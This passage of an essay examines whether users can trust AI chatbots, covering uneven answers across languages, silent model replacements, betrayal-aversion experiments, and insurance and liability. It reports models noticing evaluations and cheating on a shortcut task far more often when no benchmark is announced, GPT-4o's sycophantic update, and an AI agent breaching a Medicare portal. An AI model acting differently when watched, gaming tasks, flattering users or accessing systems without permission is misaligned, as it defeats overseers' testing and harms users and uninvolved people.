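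Users can reveal things about themselves through their English, even without writing a bio. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real users' writing requests from Chinese into English at different levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these prompts to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each extra point on a four-point scale for one aspect of fluency raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, so moving from the bottom of one scale to the top would add at most about 0.4 points. That is small for one answer, but people with weak English may use a chatbot because they need help with writing, and they would find it hard to notice the difference.

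*How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?* (2026) analysed 450 responses to mental health questions and found that, with isolated exceptions, telling a model one's sexual or gender identity did not make it avoid the question. After one disclosure, all three replies gave a mother emotional support but withheld practical guidance unless she asked again.

Newer models also refuse less. *HealMed* (2026), which tested medical questions in nine languages, found that GPT-4o refused none in English but 2% in Zulu. GPT-5.4 refused only 0.06% across all nine languages, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. A model that answers in every language can still answer worse in some of them.

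### A relationship or uneven performance?

Some users get worse help than others because the system lacks the knowledge or skills to serve them as well. Similarly, a sitter who speaks no French will do worse with a French-speaking child, however much she wants the family to call again. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. An Ethiopian user would not have got better answers by posing as an American, because the models lacked the knowledge.

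Claude's refusals in 2024 can't have the same explanation, because it often answered the same questions correctly for other people. This difference in treatment still isn't much of a relationship, since any stranger who pasted in the same bio would presumably have got the same refusals. A sitter's devotion to her nephew, by contrast, would not pass to another boy who fit his description.

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or romance, come closer. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) examined how these chatbots' replies vary with how attached the user is. When strongly attached users asked for help, replies were 19 percentage points less likely to offer advice and showed more warmth instead. But on one service, Replika, attached users who brought up troubles elsewhere in their lives were 28 points more likely to get advice. Some of the groups were small, and the paper treats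 these comparisons as exploratory.

If the pattern holds up, how the system treats a user depends partly on the bond formed in their conversations. On Hardin's account, a relationship also requires that the trustee wants *this* relationship to continue. If a company copied a user's stored conversations into a stranger's account, the stranger would probably get the same warmth, so the warmth is not evidence that anyone wants to keep this particular user.

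Cen and colleagues' definition doesn't require a relationship, and under it a platform can fail users whom its models don't fit. This is sensible for someone deciding whether to rely on a chatbot, because a person with a medical question in Swahili needs to know how good the answers are in Swahili, whatever the reason. The reason for poor answers matters more to whoever has to fix them, since a model that lacks knowledge needs better data, while a model that has it but leaves it out of its answers needs different training.

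Users can rarely compare their answers with other people's, and researchers have trouble doing so too. *Testing the Black Box* (2026) describes an attempt to find out whether health chatbots answer different people differently. The researchers wanted to vary location, browsing context and social circumstances, but they didn't know which of these the systems used, and they couldn't always reset a session to a clean start. A chatbot might give some people fuller information, or send them to a doctor sooner, without making a factual error that anyone could point to.

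### The same name, a different system

A track record is useful only while it belongs to the same party. The online sellers Nissenbaum describes could escape their records by changing their names. A chatbot's record can also stop applying, even under the same name, if the system behind it changes.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and it began to flatter users so much that the company withdrew the update within days. The name in the menu remained "GPT-4o" throughout. A small decline in the accuracy of tax advice would be harder to notice than such obvious flattery.

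How much is a track record worth if the system may change without notice? Say a translator has found that a model handles a share q of her jobs well. A typical replacement would handle a share m of them well, and the chance of a replacement in any week is c. If she learns nothing more in the meantime, the success rate she should expect n weeks from now is

m + (1 − c)ⁿ(q − m).

With q at 0.95, m at 0.7 and c at 0.05, she should expect about 0.94 next week but only 0.77 in six months. By then, most of what she learned from her record no longer applies, even though she has had no bad experience.

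New models are generally more capable than old ones, so m could easily be higher than q. The translator might then benefit from a replacement she never heard about. But a model that is better on average may not be better at legal Portuguese. A bad record can mislead her too. Someone who gave up on a chatbot in 2024 because it talked down to them has learned little about its successors.

If she keeps using the system, she will gather new evidence, but a long record may make her slow to act on it. After two hundred good translations, she will probably blame the first few bad ones on chance, and she will stop checking at about the time checking becomes useful.

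Users sometimes notice when a model is replaced and object. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some described the change as losing a friend. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, but it withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026.

The protesters still had the same app from the same company, along with a successor that OpenAI considered better. Trust in OpenAI alone should have survived the change, so their shared history seems to have been with the particular model. But much of the protest was about GPT-4o's manner, which makes it better evidence of attachment than of trust. People who didn't mind the change also had no reason to post about it.

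OpenAI's response is consistent with a financial interest in keeping users, since the subscribers who got their model back could cancel and were worth more to the company than people who paid nothing.

A developer could preserve track records by letting people keep using the same version as long as they liked. That would suit the translator, who could test a new model on old jobs before switching. But known faults would stay in use, and keeping many old models running costs money.

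### Conduct under test

People who can't build up their own record with a model may rely on testers, who can ask it far more questions than any user could. This helps only if the model behaves the same way in use as it did in testing.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, before its release. In 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

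A model can consider whether it is being tested and still act as it would have anyway, just as a babysitter who wonders whether there is a camera in the living room may be equally careful without one. But there is some evidence that the thought makes a difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit used tools that read a model's internal activity. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the readings linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. Cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about how large the effect on behaviour was, or even whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

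*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions opened with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. A tester who announced the test would have seen about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without the announcement. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated more often, and the line only reduced its rate from 57% to 53%.

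This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, it suggests that a test method that worked on one version may mislead on the next. And if users can get more honest work out of a model by falsely claiming to be running a benchmark, they have an incentive to mislead it, which a κ-trustworthy platform is supposed to rule out.

Tests can also miss how a model behaves in use because testers usually put each question to a model with no memory of the user, while real accounts carry past conversations and settings. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 800 people to paste identical questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, then put the same questions to the same models without an account. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without an account and 35% of the time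 with one. On one college medicine question, answers from the real accounts included all four options. Wang and colleagues had picked exam questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so most questions would show less variation. Even so, a user can't assume that a model that scored 80% on a test would score 80% from their account.

### Which grounds for trust survive

Of Kramer's six bases of trust, shared history is weakened most when a system changes between versions and treats users differently. A user's past experience is still good evidence of how the current version treats that user, but the user may not know when that version is replaced.

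Shared group membership is no better as a reason to trust a chatbot. People may warm to a chatbot that talks as they do, but Zhou and colleagues found that models mirror the vocabulary and organisation of the user's prompt. The same chatbot would therefore sound like a member of a different group when someone from that group used it. A person's general disposition to trust persists however many times the system is replaced, but it is not a reason to trust any particular system.

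Third parties can help if they are testers rather than friends. A friend's recommendation is based on a different account, possibly in a different language and on an earlier version. A testing body can repeat its tests at each release and report results separately for groups such as Swahili speakers and people who mention an illness. To address the problems with tests, it would need to run some from realistic accounts and, with users' permission, check the results against samples of real use.

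Roles look promising because they already cope with turnover, as they do for the site manager and the structural engineer. They can do so because somebody examines every engineer before they start. But a new model can take over an old one's name without passing any test. If a certificate for giving medical information lapsed whenever the developer changed the model, and was restored only after new tests, a patient could rely on the certificate and ignore the version number.

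Rules have the advantage of binding the company, which stays the same when the model changes. A rule might require notice before a replacement, a few months in which users can keep the old version, and a warning to groups the new one serves worse. The warning would make Smart and colleagues' minimum a legal requirement. The translator would then know when to stop relying on her record and start testing again. No rule can make the new model good at legal Portuguese, but she would find out whether it is before she sent a client a contract.

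## Whether harm from an automated system is a betrayal

Suppose the translator's new model gets a deadline wrong in a contract, and she loses the client. On Cen and colleagues' list, this is the vulnerability that comes with trust. Someone who thinks people can't trust machines would compare the loss to damage from a burst pipe, which can ruin a business but isn't a betrayal.

Frost-Arnold (2008), in *The Epistemological Importance of Trust in Science*, ties the feeling of betrayal to beliefs about what people in a relationship owe each other. A truster depends on someone partly because she believes their relationship obliges that person to do what she expects. A colleague who got the deadline wrong through carelessness would have failed to meet such an obligation. A machine that can't bear responsibility has no obligations, although the company that supplies it does.

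However, people may not feel the harm that way. Economists have tried to measure how much people dislike betrayal beyond the loss it causes, and others have replaced the trustee with a machine.

### Better odds from a person than from a marble

Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, asked whether trusting a stranger is the same as taking any other gamble. In their experiment, 85 people could take a sure $10 or a risk that paid $15 if it succeeded and $8 if it failed. Compared with the sure $10, they stood to gain $5 or lose $2, so by Coleman's rule someone who cares only about average winnings should take the risk when the chance of success is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

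In the trust game, another participant decided the outcome. She could take $15 and leave the truster $15, or take $22 and leave $8. In the second version, the risky dictator game, the possible payoffs to both people were the same, but a marble drawn from a bowl determined which they received. The third version was a lottery with nobody else involved. Comparing the first two versions isolates the effect of having a person rather than chance decide, because the other person's possible winnings are the same in both.

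Participants stated the lowest chance of success at which they would take the risk. The researchers then revealed the real chance, which was about 29% because 9 of the 31 trustees had chosen to share. Anyone who had asked for better odds got the $10, and everyone else took the risk. In theory, people have no reason to misstate their threshold, since their answer can't change the odds.

| What decided the outcome | Average lowest acceptable chance | Median |
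|---|---|---|
| A marble, with nobody else paid | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| A marble, with a second person paid | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| The second person | 0.54 | 0.50 |

People wanted odds 22 percentage points better from a person than from a marble. Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this betrayal aversion.

A formula from a later paper gives an idea of its size. Score the $15 outcome as 1, the $8 outcome as 0 and the sure $10 as s, and let b be the extra cost of getting $8 because somebody chose to leave you with it. The lowest acceptable chance of success is then

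(s + b)/(1 + b).

In the risky dictator game, the outcome depends on a marble, so there is no betrayal. That makes b zero and s 0.32. With the same s, the trust game's threshold of 0.54 makes b about 0.48. If we treat these averages as one person's answers, being betrayed felt about half as bad as the drop from $15 to $8. That is equivalent to losing more than $3, on top of the $2 the truster actually lost.

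Trusters might also have disliked giving up control, or putting someone else in an awkward position. Bohnet and Zeckhauser reply that employers in other experiments pay to punish workers who accept a generous wage and then shirk, which a dislike of giving up control wouldn't explain. This shows that betrayal makes people angry, but it is weaker evidence that they will pay beforehand to avoid it.

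### Attempts to find the effect again

The later paper, *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008), repeated the experiment in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. With the original American results included, the average gap between the trust game and the risky dictator game was 15 points. The gap ranged from 8 points in Brazil to 25 in Oman, and was not statistically significant in Brazil or China.

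Other researchers doubt the method. *Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* found that people state lower thresholds when their prospects are worse. Bohnet and colleagues had noticed that participants might expect worse odds from a marble because they suspected the experimenters of being mean, but argued that a rational person's threshold would not depend on the expected odds. If thresholds do depend on them, people could state different thresholds in the two games even if nobody minded betrayal.

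Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, had participants bet on which of three cards would come up, which of three snacks a partner would choose, or which of three divisions of money a partner would choose in a trust game. For each bet, the researchers found the known chance of winning €15 that a participant liked equally well. This separates a dislike of unknown odds from beliefs about what will happen. Participants disliked unknown odds when they bet on cards, but not when they bet on people, and a possible betrayal bothered them no more than uncertainty about a partner's choice of snack. They adjusted less to differences in likelihood when betrayal was possible, which suggests that those bets were harder to think about.

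Two more experiments failed to find betrayal aversion. Fetchenhauer and Dunning, in *Betrayal aversion versus principled trustfulness*, told people that their chance of meeting a trustworthy partner was 46% or 80%, so they didn't have to guess. Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, tested 841 people and made sure that the trust game and lottery groups thought they had the same chance of winning. Participants risked their money more readily on a person than on the lottery. By contrast, *What you don’t know won’t hurt you* varied how people's uncertainty about their partner was resolved and found a substantial effect of betrayal aversion.

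The two kinds of result may be compatible. Dunning and colleagues think that people hand over money because refusing would insult the partner. Naming a threshold for a roomful of trustees does not insult any one of them, so a fear of betrayal may show more clearly in that task. When people must say yes or no to one partner, they feel both the fear of betrayal and the wish not to insult, and the wish not to insult may be stronger.

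Neither fear of betrayal nor politeness should affect how much people entrust to a machine they regard as a mere device. People who fear betrayal should then entrust more to the machine than to a person, and those who trust people out of politeness should entrust less. These differences could cancel out, leaving the average amount entrusted to machines and people the same even if people think about the two quite differently.

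### Entrusting money to a machine

*Trust in Humans and Robots* (Schniter, Shields and Sznycer, 2018) found roughly that pattern. Investors had $10 and could send any part of it to a trustee, who received three times that amount and decided how much to return. The trustee was a person, a robot, or a robot whose winnings went to a person who made no decisions. The researchers programmed both robots to copy the past decisions of human trustees.

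People invested similar amounts in all three, but they felt differently afterwards. Contentment and frustration, which can follow any gain or loss, did not differ between human and robot trustees. Gratitude, anger, pride and guilt differed, and depended partly on whether the investor's and the robot's choices affected another person.

A human trustee who keeps the money both makes the decision and profits from it. The robot with a human beneficiary is useful because it separates the two. Someone gains from the investor's loss but hasn't chosen to take anything, whereas nobody else in the game gains when the plain robot keeps the money. A company's recommender often resembles the robot with a beneficiary, except that the company chose what to train it to do.

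A much larger body of evidence points the same way. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) combined 146 studies that compared a human partner with a machine that performed equally well. People took similar risks on both, with strong statistical evidence of no difference. The evidence on how much they said they trusted each partner was less clear. They held machines less responsible for outcomes, shared less money with them and showed less moral concern, including guilt, towards them. The studies were published between 2003 and 2024, so most of the machines were far cruder than today's.

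Equal reliance on a robot and a person therefore doesn't show whether people feel exposed to betrayal. An investor may give the robot $6 because the odds look good, but give the person the same amount because offering less would be rude.

The instructions can also change what the amount sent means. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), participants in several countries could send up to 100 points to an AI system, which received three times as many. The researchers told them that nobody knew how the AI made decisions and that it was motivated to maximise its own points. The game had only one round, so anyone who took this literally should have sent nothing. The number of points sent therefore depends partly on whether people believed the description. Apart from the participant, only the AI could gain. Making the AI more humanlike made people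 see it as more like a person, but the effects on trust differed between countries.

Real models have not behaved like pure maximisers. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) compared ChatGPT-4, Bard and Claude with human players. In a single round of a trust game, the models returned between 23% and 32% of what they received, against 17% for people. If the money triples on the way, as it usually does in this game, the investor breaks even only when a third comes back, so even the models left investors worse off. In a repeated game, people returned 34% and ChatGPT-4 returned 51%, while Bard and Claude returned between 17% and 21%. Newer models have replaced all three, so these figures are weak evidence about today's systems. But they suggest that a longer relationship does not necessarily make a machine more generous, even though it made people more generous.

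### When a system lets people down

*When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a computer game in which a player and a robot search a burning building and put out fires. Halfway through, the robot doesn't come when the player needs help. It sends a message, which may or may not include an explanation, and returns after 30 seconds. The researchers track how much the player trusts the robot as the game continues. The paper links explanation to the recovery of trust over time.

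Between people, an explanation can show that there was no betrayal, as when a sitter arrives late because she stopped to help at an accident. It can also help the truster predict what will happen next. Help with prediction is enough to restore reliance on a robot, so recovery in this game isn't evidence that players had felt betrayed. The robot also gained nothing by staying away, unlike a trustee who keeps the money.

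In *Security and Morality*, Camp, McGrath and Genkina tried to separate bad intentions from incompetence. They showed 63 students a website that offered to manage things like gifts and bill-paying, then a second site with a similar service, and asked what personal information they would give each one. Between the two sites, one group saw a notice that the privacy policy had changed, which represented bad intentions, and the other saw a stranger's personal data on the screen, which represented a technical failure.

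| Share willing to reveal | Before policy change | After policy change | Before leak | After leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card number | 16% | 9% | 29% | 13% |
| Friends' names | 53% | 34% | 65% | 68% |
| Family members' birthdays | 66% | 47% | 87% | 68% |
| Average of all twelve items | 41% | 28% | 54% | 48% |

Willingness to share fell by 13 points on average after the policy change and by 7 after the leak. Camp and colleagues conclude that users take failures of benevolence more seriously than failures of competence, even though the leak showed that the site couldn't keep anything private.

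The detailed figures support this less firmly. Willingness to reveal a credit card number fell by 16 points after the leak, but by only 7 after the policy change. Willingness to reveal a birthday fell equally in both groups, and most of the overall difference comes from the names of friends, relatives and colleagues. With about thirty students in each group, one student changes a percentage by about three points. Perhaps the students matched their caution to the danger. A leak is an obvious threat to a card number, while a company with a new policy might do anything with a list of friends.

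The students also shared less with the second site, although the researchers had told them it was an unrelated competitor. Someone betrayed by a sitter may become warier of all sitters, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by the next one. So people may share less out of caution about the whole Web as well as resentment of one company.

The experiment doesn't test whether people feel betrayed by computers themselves, because a company was behind both failures. It suggests that people's reactions to a failure depend on what they think caused it. A survey by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, which Bohnet and colleagues describe, covered crimes and unsafe products. People felt worse about intentional betrayals than about accidents with the same consequences, and chose heavier punishments for them. Selling an unsafe product can therefore be a betrayal if the seller knew about the danger.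 The translator might not mind a mistranslation but feel betrayed on learning that the company had secretly switched to a cheaper model.

### The same average, a different exposure

The size and timing of a loss matter, whatever people feel about it. One system might give its user a payoff of 0.49 every time, while another gives a payoff of 1 on 99 uses out of 100 and a loss of 50 on the other. Both average 0.49, since (99 − 50)/100 = 0.49. Cen and colleagues' minimum payoff is a long-run average, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

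They are very different to the user. Suppose the bad result comes at random, with a 1% chance at each use, and the user has savings of 40. There is an almost 10% chance that it comes in the first ten uses. If it does, the user can't cover the loss and has to stop, so the long-run average is of little help.

The danger is also hard to notice. If a system causes a disaster once in every hundred uses on average, a user still has a 37% chance of getting through a hundred uses without one. The user would need about three hundred uses without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a hundred.

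Cen and colleagues define trustworthiness for each user separately, so their definition rules out a system that always harms the same person, because that person's average would be terrible. But it misses rare harm that could happen to any user. One fix is to add a condition on the worst outcomes, such as the average over the worst 2% of uses. The steady system scores 0.49 on that measure and the risky one scores −24.5.

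*Online Trust, Trustworthiness, or Assurance?* (Cheshire, 2011) distinguishes what is at stake in an interaction from how unsure people are about the outcome. A person can know a system's failure rate exactly and still have a great deal at stake. Better statistics would help the user with savings of 40 decide whether to use the risky system, but wouldn't make it safer.

### People who never agreed to be exposed

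In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), nobody told the government until September. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Baier's definition of trust as accepted vulnerability doesn't fit the people enrolled in Medicare. They hadn't asked the agent to do anything, and most had presumably never heard of it. Unlike the translator, who chose to rely on a model knowing that it might make mistakes, they had no choice about their exposure.

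People trust strangers all the time, as Nguyen trusted other drivers before his crash, and some Australians may have trusted AI companies in the same way to keep their agents under control. But their exposure didn't come from trust, because a person who had distrusted OpenAI for years was just as exposed as one who admired it.

People can still be wronged when they didn't choose to be exposed to harm. A careless driver who runs over a pedestrian wrongs him without betraying him, because drivers owe a duty of care to everyone, whatever their relationship. OpenAI's responsibility for its agent is similar. If the Medicare members trusted anyone, it was the government that ran the scheme, and they might feel it let them down if the portal was poorly protected. Even that trust was only partly voluntary, since few people can easily do without public health insurance.

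The five elements barely cover such cases, because they describe a truster and a trustee. Cen and colleagues' definition counts only the user's payoffs, so an agent that broke into a rival traveller's booking to get its user a seat could score very well.

The threat of losing customers also protects outsiders less than it protects customers, because outsiders have no business to withdraw. Unless customers care about harm to others, only the expected penalty can deter the company from harming outsiders.

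### What liability, insurance and appeal can replace

Insurance can remove the difference between the two systems that each average 0.49. Suppose an insurer charges 0.51 per use and pays 51 after each disaster. A customer of the risky system then gets 1 − 0.51 = 0.49 from an ordinary use and −50 + 51 − 0.51 = 0.49 from a disastrous one. A real insurer would charge somewhat more to cover its costs, but many users would gladly pay that to avoid ruin.

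Insurance works if failures harm different users at different times. When a million people use copies of one model, a single fault can harm many of them on the same day, and an insurer that has collected half a million in premiums may owe far more than it has. And while a payout can replace the translator's lost fee, it can't make a published medical record private again.

Insurance also lets customers rely less on trust, as it would for the supplier, but Friedman and colleagues advise people to consider how easy it is to claim as well as how much the policy pays. If claiming $30 takes four hours of paperwork, most people will bear the loss themselves.

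Compensation should in theory work better when a machine causes the loss than when a person does. Bohnet and colleagues point out that insurance and liability reduce the material cost of betrayal but not the psychological cost. In the experiment with the marbles, people promised a refund of the $2 loss would risk nothing by relying on a marble, so they would accept any chance of success. With a person, they would still face the cost of betrayal, b, so their lowest acceptable chance would fall only from 0.54 to b/(1 − s + b), or about 0.41. A refund should therefore satisfy people almost completely if they treat a machine's failure as bad luck, but not if they blame the company behind it.

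Liability determines who pays for harm and can give the company a reason to prevent it. Bohnet and Zeckhauser note that the parties to a contract can agree to exclude liability for accidental harm but not for intentional harm. An agent's break-in is hard to place in either category, because the agent may have worked towards it step by step although nobody at the company intended it. If courts called it an accident, a company could use its terms of service to leave the cost with its users. A law could prevent this by making companies liable for their agents' actions regardless of intent, much as employers are often liable for their staff. Outsiders are better protected in one respect, because they haven't agreed to the company's terms.

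Unlike compensation, an appeal puts the decision in front of a person who can change it. Suppose a benefits system wrongly stops a disabled man's payments. Compensation next year would come too late for this month's rent, but a caseworker with the power to restore his payments could help him pay it. She can also tell him what went wrong and apologise, and he can hold her to account if she ignores the evidence. He then has somebody to trust, even if he never trusted the system. But if her managers expect her to confirm nearly every decision, he is vulnerable to her as well as to the system.

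Appeals are useful mainly for decisions that somebody can reverse, and people can appeal only if they know there is something to appeal against. The translator knows which company to complain to, and the man can see that his money has stopped. But if an unknown agent copies someone's data, that person has no account with the agent's maker, no complaints button and perhaps no idea that anything has happened. Liability and insurance can't help them until somebody tells them about the breach, and in the Medicare case even the government waited three months to hear.
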